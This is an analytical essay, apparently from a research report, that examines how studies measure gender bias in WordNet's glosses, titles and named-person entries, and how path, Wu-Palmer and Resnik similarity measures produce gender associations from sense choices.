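The search also misses counterparts that are formed differently. It counts "widow woman" as having no male form, although "widowman" is in the list of titles that exist only in "-man". Their glosses are identical except that one describes a woman whose husband is dead and the other a man whose wife is dead. The search missed this pair apparently because one is written as two words and the other as one. It also counts "leading man" as having no female form, although WordNet has "leading lady", and it misses the pairs "washwoman" and "washerman", and "merman" and "mermaid". Most of the 320 would have no partner under any matching method, but the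 gap is somewhat smaller than the search's counts indicate.

### How well the count holds up

A search for words ending in "-man" can return words where those letters have nothing to do with men. In *-man/-men*, an entry in the Women's Media Center's guide to language, Maggio points out that a Roman or a German may be of either sex and that "talisman" comes from Greek. McCrae and colleagues had this problem when they searched by word endings. They checked the 1,092 candidates by hand and found that only 556 were gendered.

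If half of the entries that Zhu and colleagues found were false matches, their result would be worthless. Their word lists show far fewer. "German" and "Roman" are absent, perhaps because the filter for proper nouns removed them. Four entries clearly don't belong:

- "brahman", a member of a Hindu caste, from Sanskrit
- "dragoman", an interpreter, from Arabic
- "cousin-german", a first cousin, in which "german" means closely related
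- "ingerman", apparently the name of a people

"Ombudsman" is a borderline case because English borrowed it from Swedish, where the ending means "man". "Heidelberg man", "Piltdown man" and "Rhodesian man" contain the generic "man", but they name fossils. Even if all eight had neutral glosses, removing them would lower the neutral share for "-man" only from 79.3 to 78.9 percent.

McCrae and colleagues had so many more false matches because they searched for words ending in any of the words that WordNet places under "man" or "woman". They had to drop "ex" and "cat" from the list of endings. Their figure is a good reason to check the results of a suffix search by hand, but it doesn't give the error rate for a search limited to "-man" and "-woman".

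Repetition is a bigger problem than false matches. Zhu and colleagues counted every lemma separately, so a synset with several lemmas ending in "-man" appears several times. For example, "beef man", "cattleman" and "cow man" share one gloss. More than a dozen titles also appear in two spellings or slight variants, such as "hit man" and "hitman" or "ploughman" and "plowman". These entries aren't independent, so a significance test that treats all 459 as separate would overstate the evidence. Counting synsets would better measure how often lexicographers made each choice.

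The "-person" row provides little evidence about job titles. Eight of its entries end in "people", as in "Dutch people", and most of the rest are descriptions such as "shy person" or "homeless person". It would be surprising if any of them had a gendered gloss.

Zhu and colleagues also did not check the WordNet labels against human judgment. They tested their method on 100 passages from exam questions, where it identified people with about 94 percent accuracy and got the gender right every time. But every person in those passages was linked to a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and most glosses have no such pronoun. The method labels whatever is left over as neutral, so errors in parsing the glosses would tend to inflate the number of neutral labels for both endings.

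The comparison between "-man" and "-woman" also mixes different kinds of titles, because most "-man" titles have no female form, while most "-woman" titles have a male one. A fairer comparison uses only the 62 titles that have both forms. Among these, 35 of the "-man" entries (56 percent) have a neutral gloss, against 15 of the "-woman" entries (24 percent). The odds ratio falls from about 15 to about 4. The asymmetry remains, but most of its apparent size comes from the hundreds of "-man" titles that have no female form.

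### Is a neutral "policeman" biased?

Zhu and colleagues treat a neutral gloss on a "-man" word as a form of bias. They follow Hitti and colleagues (2019), who classify "explicit marking of sex" as a structural bias, meaning one that lies in the form of the language. On this view, "policeman" is biased because it contains "man" but names a group that includes women, regardless of what the lexicographer intended.

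The gloss could also be an attempt at fairness, since "a member of a police force" does not define the police as men. If so, counting it as evidence of bias faults lexicographers for the neutral wording that critics of dictionaries have asked for.

The neutral gloss for "policeman" has a simpler explanation. A gloss in WordNet applies to a whole synset, and "policeman" shared its synset with "police officer" and "officer", so a male gloss would have defined those words as male too. Once the lexicographers had decided the three were synonyms, they had little choice but to write a neutral definition. The same is true of "serviceman", which shared a synset with "military personnel".

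Ordinary dictionaries, which define each word separately, disagree about whether *policeman* refers only to men. Dictionary.com's page has an American definition, "a member of a police force or body", and a similar British one from the Collins English Dictionary. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines the word as "a male police officer". The American Heritage Dictionary allows both readings and defines "man" in words like "milkman" and "congressman" as a human or an adult male human in a particular occupation. Collins adds a note that the gender-neutral form is "police officer", which suggests that its editors don't consider "policeman" fully neutral. Neutral definitions are therefore common, and a dictionary can give one even when its editors know that many readers take the word to mean a man.

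WordNet's definitions of words ending in "-man" treat gender inconsistently. A ferryman is "a man who operates a ferry", but an airman is "someone who operates an aircraft". An assemblyman is "someone", while a statesman is "a man", even though a stateswoman is defined as "a woman statesman", which is a contradiction if a statesman has to be a man. The Princeton lexicographers seem to have decided word by word, rather than following a policy of removing gender or keeping it.

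If WordNet defined "policeman" as a man who belongs to a police force and changed nothing else, it would have one fewer neutral "-man" entry and so would be slightly less biased by Zhu and colleagues' measure. But "police officer" shares that gloss, so it would also mean a man, and the general category would exclude women. The measure is therefore a poor guide to what should be changed, because it can improve when an entry gets worse.

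The neutral gloss on "policeman" is therefore not good evidence of bias by itself, but the arrangement of the related synsets is better evidence. "Policeman" named the whole profession, "policewoman" was a special case below it, and male officers had no synset of their own until Open English Wordnet added one in 2024. Among the 62 paired titles, the "-man" forms are also more than twice as likely as the "-woman" forms to have a neutral gloss, which supports the same conclusion. English speakers have long used "policeman" for any officer and "policewoman" only for women, so the lexicographers may have copied this male default from ordinary usage. They still chose to encode it in a hierarchy, which lets programs treat a policewoman as a kind of policeman.

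## Pronouns, definitions and named people

The entry for "researcher" in Princeton WordNet combines gender-neutral words with a masculine gloss, the reverse of "policeman", which is a masculine word with a neutral gloss. Its synset contains "researcher", "research worker" and "investigator", and its hypernym is "scientist", but the gloss is "a scientist who devotes himself to doing research". Taken literally, this means that every researcher is a man. It also means that every fieldworker and postdoc is a man, because hyponyms inherit the features of the synsets above them.

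The lexicographer almost certainly meant researchers of any gender and wrote "himself" only because "devote" needed a reflexive pronoun. "A scientist who does research" would have avoided the problem. Another sense of "investigator" has the gloss "someone who investigates", which has no gendered pronoun.

A program that compares the full text of glosses will detect the pronoun, but one that follows links up to "male" will miss it. The labelling method of Zhu and colleagues, which treats "researcher" as neutral because "scientist" is neutral, will also miss it.

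Open English Wordnet now has "themself", but the old wording remains in places such as the interlingual index, a shared list of concepts that connects wordnets in different languages. DanNet, the Danish wordnet, links its words "forsker" and "videnskabsmand" (literally "man of science") to this concept and displays the index's definition, which uses "himself".

### Two counts of generic "he"

Zhu and colleagues used a parser to search the glosses of gender-neutral nouns for people in WordNet 3.0. They found 100 glosses in which a pronoun refers back to the main noun, as "himself" refers back to "scientist". Of these, 67 used a male pronoun for a person of any gender, and the other 33 used inclusive wording such as "he or she" or "they".

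Those 100 are among 11,493 neutral entries, so fewer than one in a hundred has a pronoun of this kind. The lexicographers rarely used a pronoun, but when they did, they usually chose generic "he".

McCrae and colleagues searched more widely. They took the glosses in the 2023 release of Open English Wordnet, including those of verbs, and classified every use of "he", "she" and their other forms:

| Category | What the pronoun refers to | Male | Female |
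|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | someone who is clearly male or female | 839 | 157 |
| Unbiased | anyone, in a phrase such as "his or her" | 37 | 3 |
| Biased | an ungendered noun, with a pronoun of one gender | 181 | 2 |
| Unclear | a word that may be gendered, such as "pope" | 8 | 0 |
| Incidental | someone whose gender the context doesn't settle, usually in an example inside the gloss | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 1,069 | 164 |

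By this count, 17 percent of the male pronouns are biased. This is not directly comparable to the 67 percent that Zhu and colleagues found, because they excluded glosses about men and women before counting, while most of the 1,069 male pronouns here refer to someone who is male. Of the 223 pronouns that McCrae and colleagues found with ungendered nouns, 181 (81 percent) are male generics.

That is now higher than 67 percent, partly because McCrae and colleagues didn't search for "they". Glosses that already used it count as inclusive in Zhu and colleagues' study but don't appear in McCrae and colleagues'. The studies also counted different units. Zhu and colleagues counted lemmas, so the gloss for "researcher" can count three times, although it contains only one pronoun.

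The two numbers in the row for unbiased pronouns should be about equal, since "his or her" contains one pronoun of each gender, but they aren't. McCrae and colleagues may have counted each phrase once, under the pronoun that comes first. If so, the table slightly understates the number of female pronouns, but the biased row isn't affected.

The two biased female pronouns are in the entries for the noun "shopper" and the verb "shepherd". Wordnik, a website that displays entries from several dictionaries, reproduces the WordNet 3.0 gloss for "shopper" in the sense of an agent who compares prices at competing stores, which ends with "the store that employs her". Visual Thesaurus defines "shepherd" as "watch over like a shepherd, as a teacher of her pupils". McCrae and colleagues point out that shopper and teacher are traditionally female occupations. The lexicographers used "he" as the default,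 for scientists and for people in general, but wrote "she" only where a stereotype about a particular job suggested a woman.

The "shopper" gloss also suggests that the parser missed some cases. Zhu and colleagues searched the data that contains it, but their 100 cases are 67 male generics and 33 inclusive wordings, and a gloss with "her" is neither. "Her" comes at the end of a long gloss, far from the noun it refers to, "agent", and parsers have trouble linking words that far apart. The 67 is therefore better read as a share of the 100 than as a complete count.

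### Women defined through men

A gloss can also make a neutral word male through its main noun. In HyperDic's entry for *horseman*, which follows the older WordNet data, "horseman" shares a synset with "equestrian" and "horseback rider", and the gloss for all three is "a man skilled in equitation". This defines an equestrian as a man, although the word has no gender marker. Wordnik shows the same gloss near Wiktionary's definition of the noun, "an equestrian person". Under Zhu and colleagues' labelling method, "equestrian" would count as a male entry.

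The synset for "horsewoman" is a hyponym of the one containing "equestrian" and "horseback rider", and its gloss, "a woman horseman", is the same kind of contradiction as "a woman statesman". "Jockey" is in the same branch and has a neutral gloss, but its hypernym defines jockeys as men. DanNet's copy of the newer Open English Wordnet data defines "equestrian" and "horseback rider" as "a person skilled in equitation", which removes the contradiction for those two words.

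Zhu and colleagues compared the glosses of the 62 titles that have both a "-man" and a "-woman" form. In ten of them, the male form has a detailed gloss and the female form has a simpler one based on another entry. They don't report how many pairs show the reverse. They recommend writing a full definition for every form, so that readers don't have to look up "horseman" to understand "horsewoman".

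Their ten cases include two kinds of gloss that deserve different treatment. An oarswoman is "a woman oarsman" and an assemblywoman is "a woman assemblyman", so both definitions depend on a masculine word. The fault in "a woman horseman" is that the entry it depends on excludes women. A businesswoman is "a female businessperson" and a newswoman is "a female newsperson". These definitions also depend on another entry, but a neutral one, which is how dictionaries ordinarily define a special case. Writing them out in full would repeat the general definition without making anything clearer.

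### Are women's definitions shorter?

McCrae and colleagues measured the glosses of role words in Princeton WordNet 3.1. Because that version rarely marked gender reliably, they classified each synset by the gender of its counterpart in the 2024 release.

| Role synsets in version 3.1 | Number | Average words | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 309 | 9.61 | 51.50 |
| Female | 324 | 8.08 | 42.83 |
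| Neutral | 6,023 | 9.52 | 55.11 |

Glosses for female roles are about a word and a half (16 percent) shorter than those for male roles. Glosses for male and neutral roles are almost the same length.

Glosses like "a woman horseman" may account for much of this difference. If about 75 of the 324 female glosses were three words long and the rest matched the male average, the female average would be 8.08. McCrae and colleagues don't report how many glosses have this form, so this calculation shows only that a minority of entries could produce the gap.

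The glosses of named people, who cannot be defined as the female version of someone else, give some support to this explanation. In the 2024 release, these glosses average 13.98 words for men and 13.54 for women, a difference of about 3 percent. If the lexicographers had simply taken less care over women's glosses, one would expect a larger gap here too.

Average gloss length is a reasonable way to find entries worth checking, but a poor measure of their quality. A short gloss can be complete. McCrae and colleagues defend "a female actor" as an efficient definition of "actress", and it is hard to see what a longer one would add if "actor" is neutral. Length also doesn't guarantee a fair definition. The gloss for "honest woman" has 24 words, well above average, and ends with a remark about pregnancy.

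### The sentiment test

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether glosses describe women more negatively than men. They used the 52 "-man" and 14 "-woman" entries that have a gendered gloss and no counterpart for the other gender. An automatic scorer rated each gloss from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The male entries averaged 0.056 and the female entries −0.141. A gap this large would be fairly unusual if the two groups differed only by chance (*t*-test, *p* = 0.035).

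The scorer was VADER. Hutto and Gilbert's *VADER* presents it as a simple rule-based model for social media text. According to its documentation, VADER-Sentiment-Analysis, it relies on a lexicon, so it scores a text by the emotional words in it. This suits a post in which somebody is complaining, but a dictionary gloss can contain a grim word without expressing any opinion. For example, any accurate gloss of "comfort woman", a woman forced into prostitution for Japanese servicemen during the Second World War, has to sound negative, and VADER might give a euphemism a better score.

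With only 14 female entries, a few words can change the average. Repeated glosses are also a problem here, since the 14 entries have only 12 distinct glosses. The *p*-value of 0.035 is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that this repetition could affect whether the result is significant.

The selection of entries is a more serious problem. WordNet has 320 "-man" entries without a "-woman" form, but the test left out 268 of them because their glosses are neutral. On the female side, it left out only "needlewoman". The full list of "-man" titles includes negative ones such as "con man", "hit man" and "stickup man". These stayed in the test if the gloss used a noun like "man" for the person, but not if it used "thief" or "killer". The male average therefore depends partly on which noun the lexicographer chose.

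Even if the difference is real, it comes largely from which entries WordNet includes. More of the male titles are jobs, and a gloss such as "a man employed to operate an elevator" has few words that a sentiment scorer would rate as positive or negative. Comparing matched entries would be a better test of the wording itself, but the few available pairs give mixed results. The glosses for "disagreeable person" and "disagreeable woman" mean almost the same thing. A "slovenly woman" is dirty and untidy, but a "slovenly person" is "a coarse obnoxious person", which is arguably worse. The sentiment test is weak evidence that WordNet defines women harshly. WordNet's inclusion of "loose woman" and "kept woman" but not "loose man" or "kept man" is better evidence of a double standard, and it doesn't depend on a scorer.

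### Who gets an entry by name

WordNet also has entries for thousands of famous people, most of them men. Zhu and colleagues drew 100 names at random from the 8,652 proper nouns they had set aside and looked up each one on Wikipedia, because the glosses often give no gender. The entry for "Sand", for instance, describes a French writer without indicating that George Sand was a woman. The sample contained 85 males, 14 females and one group of people. Eight of the 99 individuals were fictional.

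McCrae and colleagues obtained a larger count by matching entries to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender. In the 2024 release, they identified 2,722 synsets for named men and 398 for named women, so 87 percent were men, compared with 86 percent in Zhu and colleagues' sample. The match with Wikidata is only partial, and it leaves out two people with a non-binary identity, but the two methods agree closely, which suggests that the proportion is about right.

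Counting names instead of people widens the gap, to 6,778 lemmas for men and 845 for women. This is because WordNet lists several forms of many names, with an average of 2.5 per man and 2.1 per woman. Synsets are the better unit for measuring who is included because they count each person once.

This imbalance differs from a male default in common nouns. The imbalance depends on which famous people WordNet includes, while a male default concerns whether the definition of a general word such as "researcher" covers women. WordNet names seven men for every woman and defines a researcher as someone who devotes "himself" to research, and it could correct either problem without changing the other.

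Part of the imbalance exists because societies long excluded women from the roles that made people famous, as McCrae and colleagues note. The editors' choices may also have contributed. The counts can't separate the two causes, because they don't cover the people the editors could have included but left out.

The two problems can still affect each other in a program. Before WordNet distinguished classes from instances, anyone who counted the entries below a role word counted kinds of people and famous individuals together. Miller and Hristea inspected 24,073 candidate synsets by hand and marked 7,671 of them as instances, including people, cities and rivers. Programs have been able to skip these instances since version 2.1. A program that doesn't skip them will still find many more male pronouns than female ones in the glosses, even where each pronoun correctly describes a real person. McCrae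 and colleagues link the 1,069 male pronouns they counted to this surplus of male figures.

Adding several thousand women could balance the list, but it would conflict with the project's policy. According to McCrae and colleagues, the guidelines state that the database doesn't need to name every person and that other resources do this better. At the time of the 2024 release, the project also had a moratorium on adding or removing proper nouns. According to Open English Wordnet's *Downloads*, the release of 31 December 2025 moved proper nouns to a separate resource, Open English Namenet. The standard 2025 edition no longer includes them, while an edition called "2025+" adds a curated set back and has about the same coverage as earlier releases. The "2025+" edition therefore probably keeps most of the imbalance among famous people, which the standard edition avoids.

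## How similarity measures turn entries into gender associations

Many programs use WordNet only to get a number for how close two words are in meaning, and they calculate it from the links between synsets. The difference between two such numbers gives a gender association. For a word *w* and a similarity measure *s*, it is

*G*(*w*) = *s*(*w*, "man") − *s*(*w*, "woman")

The measure puts *w* closer to "man" if the result is positive and closer to "woman" if it is negative. Researchers calculate the same kind of difference from word embeddings, which programs learn from text instead of from a hierarchy.

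The formula does not specify which measure to use or which meanings of each word to compare. "Man" has eleven noun senses in Princeton WordNet and "woman" has four, so the choice of meanings can determine the result.

### Three measures

Path similarity counts links. A program starts at one synset, climbs to an ancestor that it shares with the other synset, and goes down from there. If the shortest route of this kind has *d* links, the score is

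path similarity = 1 / (*d* + 1)

Two words in the same synset have *d* = 0 and score 1. The adult senses of "man" and "woman" are two links apart, by way of "adult", so they score 1/3.

Wu-Palmer similarity also takes account of depth. Wu and Palmer proposed it in 1994 to compare verbs for machine translation from English to Chinese, according to Yang and Yin (2022), in *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*. The idea is that a link near the top of the hierarchy covers a larger difference in meaning than a link near the bottom. Le and Fokkens (2015), in *Taxonomy Beats Corpus in Similarity Identification, but Does It Matter?*, give the formula as

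Wu-Palmer similarity = 2 × depth(*c*) / (*d*(*a*, *c*) + *d*(*b*, *c*) + 2 × depth(*c*))

Here *c* is the lowest common subsumer of *a* and *b*, depth(*c*) is the number of links from *c* to the top of the hierarchy, and *d*(*a*, *c*) is the number of links from *a* up to *c*. "Adult" is four links below the top by the shortest route, so the adult senses of "man" and "woman" score 8/10, or 0.8, compared with 0.33 under path similarity.

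Yang and Yin write the formula differently, as one minus the distance between the two synsets divided by the sum of their depths. The two versions usually agree, but they can differ when a synset has more than one route to the top, as "person" does. Vocabulary.com's entry for *person* shows two hypernyms, "organism" and "causal agent". From "person", the top is three links away through "causal agent" and six through "organism". "Woman" and "human" meet only at "organism", but the shortest route from "woman" to the top doesn't pass through it. A program's score for that pair therefore depends on which version it uses.

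The third measure uses information content, which is higher for synsets that are rarer in text. Philip Resnik proposed it in 1995:

Resnik similarity = −log *P*(*c*)

*P*(*c*) is the probability that a random noun from a large collection of texts names *c* or something below *c* in the hierarchy. Every noun is below "entity", so "entity" has a probability of 1 and an information content of 0. If two synsets share several ancestors, *c* is the one with the highest information content. The measure does not use the number of links between synsets. It also depends on the texts used to count the nouns, so two researchers with the same copy of WordNet can get different gender associations.

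### What the scores can capture

Le and Fokkens compared measures of this kind with human judgments. In one set of word pairs, SimLex-999, people had rated how similar the two words were, rather than how strongly they were associated. "Coffee" and "cup", for example, are associated but not similar. On the nouns and verbs in this set, path similarity had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings, and Wu-Palmer had 0.47. Two models trained on text reached 0.42 and 0.45.

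The order reversed on MEN, a set in which people had rated any kind of relatedness. Both WordNet measures fell to 0.39, and the text models rose to 0.77 and 0.61. This limits what a gender association from WordNet can mean. If people connect a job with women the way they connect coffee with cups, a text model may pick that up, but WordNet's links mostly record what kind of thing each word names.

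Le and Fokkens also found that all the measures ranked pairs well when their similarities differed widely, but barely better than chance when their similarities were close. A gender association of a few hundredths for a single word is therefore weak evidence.

### Which meaning to compare

The simplest rule takes the first sense of each word. It is quick, but it depends on the order in which WordNet lists the senses, and it can select a sense that doesn't refer to a person. In AudioEnglish's copy of the WordNet entry for *cleaner*, the first sense is "a preparation used in cleaning something", and the person whose occupation is cleaning is the third. A program that uses first senses to test whether *cleaner* is closer to *man* or *woman* will therefore compare both words with a cleaning product instead of a worker.

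The main alternative is the best match. A program scores every sense of one word against every sense of the other and keeps the highest result:

*s*(*w*, *v*) = the maximum of *s*(*w*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) over all senses *i* of *w* and *j* of *v*

Le and Fokkens follow Resnik in using this rule, reasoning that people who compare two words probably compare suitable senses. "Queen" is similar to "princess" when it means a royal woman, but not when it means a chess piece. The rule is sensible for most pairs.

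Under this rule, an extra sense can raise a word's best-match score but never lower it, because adding numbers to a list cannot reduce its maximum. "Man", with eleven senses, therefore has more chances of being close to a given word than "woman", with four.

Best matching also gives a rare sense the same weight as a common one. Yang and Yin regard ignoring sense frequency as an advantage of counting links, and it probably is for metaphors and unusual meanings. Here, however, it means a somewhat archaic use of "woman" for a cleaner counts as much as the word's ordinary meaning.

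### Tracing the links

A small example shows how much the rule matters by using path similarity to compare "man" and "woman" with "person", "human", "soldier" and "cleaner" in Princeton WordNet 3.0. The links for "man" are in AudioEnglish's copy of its entry, and those for "woman" in Infoplease's *Synonyms of woman*. *Soldier* places soldiers under "enlisted person", which is under the armed-forces sense of "man". Infoplease places "laborer" under "workman" (*Synonyms of laborer*) and "worker" directly under "person".

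| Starting sense | Route up to "person" | Links |
|---|---|---|
| "man", an adult male | adult → person | 2 |
| "man", any human being | person | 1 |
| "man", a member of the armed forces | skilled worker → worker → person | 3 |
| "woman", an adult female | adult → person | 2 |
| "woman", a cleaner | cleaner → laborer → workman → employee → worker → person | 6 |
| "soldier", in an army | enlisted person → "man" in the armed forces → skilled worker → worker → person | 5 |
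| "cleaner", by occupation | laborer → workman → employee → worker → person | 5 |

"Human" is missing from the table because its hypernym chain doesn't include "person". The chain runs through "hominid" and other animal categories to "organism", which is also a hypernym of "person".

### First senses give no gap

If only the first sense of each word is used, "person" is two links from both "man" and "woman", so it scores 1/3 with each. "Soldier" is five links below "person", which puts it seven links from both "man" and "woman", so it scores 1/8 with each.

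Any route from "human", or from "cleaner" as a substance, to an adult man or woman has to come down through "person", and the last two links are equally long for both sexes. The exact distances for these two words therefore don't affect the result. All four gender associations are exactly zero.

The same reasoning applies to most of the vocabulary. The first senses of "man" and "woman" share the hypernym "adult". "Man" also has the hypernym "male", and "woman" has "female". All three hypernyms are directly below "person". A score based on first senses can therefore favour one sex only if the word being compared with "man" and "woman" is itself under "male" or "female".

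A first-sense measure is a poor test of whether WordNet treats men and women alike. It gives "actress" a score of zero because the older data had no link from that word to "female". McCrae and colleagues found many other words whose gender was plain from their lemmas or gloss but missing from the synset directly above them. The measure can miss the gender of these words completely, so a researcher might mistake a column of zeros for balance.

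### Best matches do

With the best match over all senses, every one of the four words has a gap:

| Word | Score with "man" | Score with "woman" | Gender association |
|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 0.500 | 0.333 | +0.167 |
| "human" | 1.000 | at most 0.167 | at least +0.833 |
| "soldier" | 0.333 | 0.125 | +0.208 |
| "cleaner" | 0.143 | 0.500 | −0.357 |

"Person" is closer to "man" than to "woman" because the generic sense of "man" is one link below "person". "Human" shares a synset with "man", so their similarity score is 1. "Woman" has no sense in that part of the hierarchy, so its shortest route to "human" goes up to "organism" and down through "hominid", which takes more than five links.

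"Soldier" is two links from the armed-forces sense of "man". "Cleaner" is one link from the housework sense of "woman" but six links from the nearest sense of "man", which is the generic one.

The gap arises because "man", one of the words in the comparison, can also mean a member of the armed forces. Nothing in these chains classes soldiers as male. WordNet defines a soldier as "an enlisted man or woman who serves in an army", and it lists "Wac", a member of the Women's Army Corps, as a kind of soldier. A list of senses can therefore produce a gender association even when no link, gloss or example gives the target word a gender.

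Deleting one sense at a time shows how much each gap depends on a single sense. Without the generic sense of "man", the gap for "person" is zero. Without the armed-forces sense, the gap for "soldier" falls from 0.208 to 0.018. Without the housework sense of "woman", "cleaner", the most female of the four words, goes from −0.357 to +0.018, which is slightly male.

The remaining 0.018 is no accident. The generic sense of "man" is one link below "person", while the closest senses of "woman" are two links below it. For a role word *n* links below "person", with no closer route to either word, the gender association is

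1 / (*n* + 2) − 1 / (*n* + 3) = 1 / ((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3))

This difference is always positive. It is 0.083 for a word directly under "person", such as "worker", and 0.018 for a word five links down. "Worker" therefore seems more than four times as male as an occupation five links down. The difference depends on how many levels the lexicographers put between the job and "person", not on who does the work.

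Role words that reach "person" by way of "adult" are an exception, because their paths join those of the adult senses of both words before reaching "person". For the rest, the lean is tiny but always in the same direction, so averaging over thousands of role words would not remove it. With that many words, a researcher could easily find it statistically significant.

English speakers use "man" for a human being and for a soldier, and they don't use "woman" in either way. The best-match result, which puts "man" closer to both words, reflects this difference and could be defended as correct on those grounds. But it describes the range of meanings of "man", so calling it the gender association of "soldier" attributes it to the wrong word.

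### Matching the senses first

A fairer comparison would use only senses in which "man" and "woman" are counterparts. WordNet marks two such pairs as antonyms: the adult male and adult female, and the man and woman who play a significant role in someone's life, as in "she takes good care of her man". If the comparison uses only these pairs and "cleaner" means the person, all four words in the example again score zero.

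Even these counterparts have different links. The romantic sense of "man" has two hypernyms, "lover" and "male", while the same sense of "woman" has only "female". "Lover" is therefore one link from "man" and at least two from "woman", which gives it a gender association of at least +0.167 under path similarity. This gap does come from the hierarchy. The gloss for "man" includes "husband or lover or boyfriend" and the gloss for "woman" includes "wife or mistress or girlfriend", so the lexicographers may have linked only "man" to "lover" simply because only its gloss contains the word.

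This finding is more useful than the gap for "soldier", because an editor could fix the problem by adding or removing one link. To close the gap for "soldier", an editor would have to change what "man" can mean or give "woman" a matching sense.

### The same entries under other measures

Wu-Palmer similarity also puts "person" closer to "man" than to "woman" when the generic sense of "man" counts, but the gap is smaller than the 0.167 from path similarity. If *p* is the depth of "person", the score is 2*p*/(2*p* + 1) with "man" and 2*p*/(2*p* + 2) with "woman". The gap is 0.107 if *p* is three, by way of "causal agent", and 0.066 if *p* is six, by way of "organism". Neither route has anything to do with gender, yet taking the "organism" route instead of the "causal agent" route reduces the gender association by more than a third.

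Leacock and Chodorow's measure, which Yang and Yin describe as equivalent to simple link counting apart from a logarithm, ranks words in the same order as path similarity but changes the relative sizes of the gaps. The gap for "soldier" is 1.25 times the gap for "person" under path similarity and about 2.4 times on the logarithmic scale. A statement that one word is "twice as male" as another therefore means little without the name of the measure.

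Resnik similarity changes the picture more, because it depends only on the most informative ancestor that two senses share. These are the ancestors that decide the best matches:

| Word | Shared with "man" | Shared with "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| "person" | "person" | "person" |
| "human" | the species synset | "organism" |
| "soldier" | the armed-forces synset | "worker" |
| "cleaner" | "worker" | "cleaner" |

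With Resnik similarity, the gap for "person" disappears. The generic sense of "man" is fewer links from "person" than any sense of "woman" is, but Resnik similarity depends on the shared ancestor, which is "person" for both words, and not on the number of links. The small male lean of role words under "person" disappears for the same reason wherever "person" is the most informative ancestor that the role word shares with "man" and with "woman".

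The other three words keep a gap in the same direction as before. The ordinary sense of "woman" shares the category "person" with "soldier", but the cleaning-lady sense shares "worker", which is more specific. The closest match between the two words therefore uses the cleaning-lady sense. Oddly, this makes "woman" more similar to "soldier" and slightly reduces the male association of "soldier", though the reason isn't visible in the final score.

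### Lists of related terms and scores for pairs

A researcher could also look for bias by comparing all the terms that WordNet links to "man" with those it links to "woman", or by scoring male and female forms such as "hero" and "heroine" against each other. The choice of senses is a problem for these methods too.

The list for "man" is likely to be longer simply because the word has more senses. The AudioEnglish copy of the entry links "man" to "checker" and "tile" through the board game piece sense, and to *Homo habilis* through the species sense. "Hyperdactyly", the condition of having extra fingers or toes, is linked to the species sense as a topic. A program that collects terms from every sense of "man" will pick up words like these that have nothing to do with men. A longer list for "man" is therefore poor evidence that WordNet connects more words with men than with women.

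Merging the lists would be better than comparing their lengths, since every term could then have a score with both words, but it wouldn't remove the imbalance. If the list for "man" were twice as long and few terms were on both, about two thirds of the merged list would come from the "man" list, and an average over it would give those terms about twice the total weight of the rest.

Scores for pairs of male and female forms are also hard to interpret. "Alumnus" and "alumna" score 1.0 in the Princeton data because they share a synset, which means WordNet treats them as synonyms. McCrae and colleagues regard this as a fault. When they split the words into separate synsets under "graduate", the path similarity fell from 1 to 1/3. The revision made the entries more accurate but lowered the score, so the similarity of a male and a female form cannot serve as a measure of fairness.

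A Wu-Palmer score of only 0.125 for "hero" and "heroine" could not come from comparing two people. "Person" is at least three links below the top of the hierarchy, and Yang and Yin give the maximum depth as 16, so any two synsets under "person" would score at least 6/32, or about 0.19. A lower score must involve a meaning outside that branch. "Heroine" can mean a brave woman or a character in a novel, so the program may have compared a real person with a fictional one.

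If 0.125 is a path score, the two senses are seven links apart, as far as an adult woman is from a soldier. Two senses for people could be that far apart, but a brave man and a brave woman should be much closer. Either way, the number is more likely to reflect the choice of senses than how WordNet classifies heroines. Anyone who publishes such scores should list the two synsets compared for each one, so that readers can see when a program has compared the wrong meanings.

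### What happens when "policeman" gains a link

In the Princeton data, "policeman" shared a synset with "police officer" and had no link to "man". A first-sense measure therefore gave it a gender association of zero. The measure also gave "policewoman" zero, because that word was in the same neutral synset.

Open English Wordnet now has a separate synset for "policeman" directly under "man", and "policewoman" has a link to "woman". The distances change as follows:

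- from "policeman" to "man": one link, for a score of 1/2
- from "policeman" to "woman": three links, by way of "man" and "adult", for a score of 1/4

The gender association of "policeman" rises from 0 to +0.25, and that of "policewoman" moves to −0.25. These scores reflect what the editors now take the words to mean, a male officer and a female one, so the gap between them does not show that the revision made WordNet more biased. "Police officer" is a better test for bias, and its first-sense score is still zero because it has not moved into the branch for men.

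Scores for "soldier" should change in the opposite direction. In Open English Wordnet, the armed-forces sense of "man" is now a synset for men only, one link below the old synset for any member of the armed forces. "Woman" now has a servicewoman sense. If "enlisted person" is still under the older, neutral synset and the servicewoman synset is linked in the same way as the serviceman synset, "soldier" is three links from both "man" and "woman". The best-match gap of 0.208 then disappears without any change to the entry for "soldier".

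Open English Wordnet no longer lists the housework sense under "woman", but it keeps the generic sense of "man". Removing the dated sense was reasonable. However, if the chain above "cleaner" is otherwise the same, this is the deletion from the worked example, and a program that uses best matches will shift "cleaner" towards men and give it a slightly male association.

### Climbing to an ancestor or following any link

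All of these scores are based on a route that goes up to a shared ancestor and then down. Some measures allow other routes and can give a different result for the same entry.

In 1989, Rada and colleagues defined the distance between two concepts as the smallest number of links separating them in a hierarchy. Taken literally, this definition allows a route that goes down and then up. After the revision, "police officer" is two links from "man", because a program can go down from "police officer" to "policeman" and then up to "man". A measure that only follows links upward from each concept cannot use this route, because "policeman" is below "police officer".

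In this case the shortcut has an equivalent for women, through "policewoman", but there is no equivalent when a job has only a male form, such as "hodman". If such an entry links to "man", the neutral job above it is two links from "man" and may be much further from "woman". A measure that follows links in any direction would then give the neutral word a male association just because English has no female form of a narrower term. If a measure follows only upward links, "-man" words below a neutral job don't affect that job's association.

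Antonym links tend to make gender associations smaller, because a program that follows them treats the opposition between men and women as closeness. WordNet directly links the adult senses of "man" and "woman", and if a program counts this link as one step, a word's distances from the two can differ by at most one step. "Policeman" is then two steps from "woman" instead of three, and its gender association drops from 0.25 to 0.17, although its entry is unchanged.

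Sussna's 1993 measure handles this by giving different kinds of links different lengths. As Yang and Yin report, a link between synonyms has a length of 0, an antonym link 2.5, and a link to a hypernym or hyponym between 1 and 2. The exact length depends on how many links of that type leave the synset. With *n* links, it is

2 − 1/*n*

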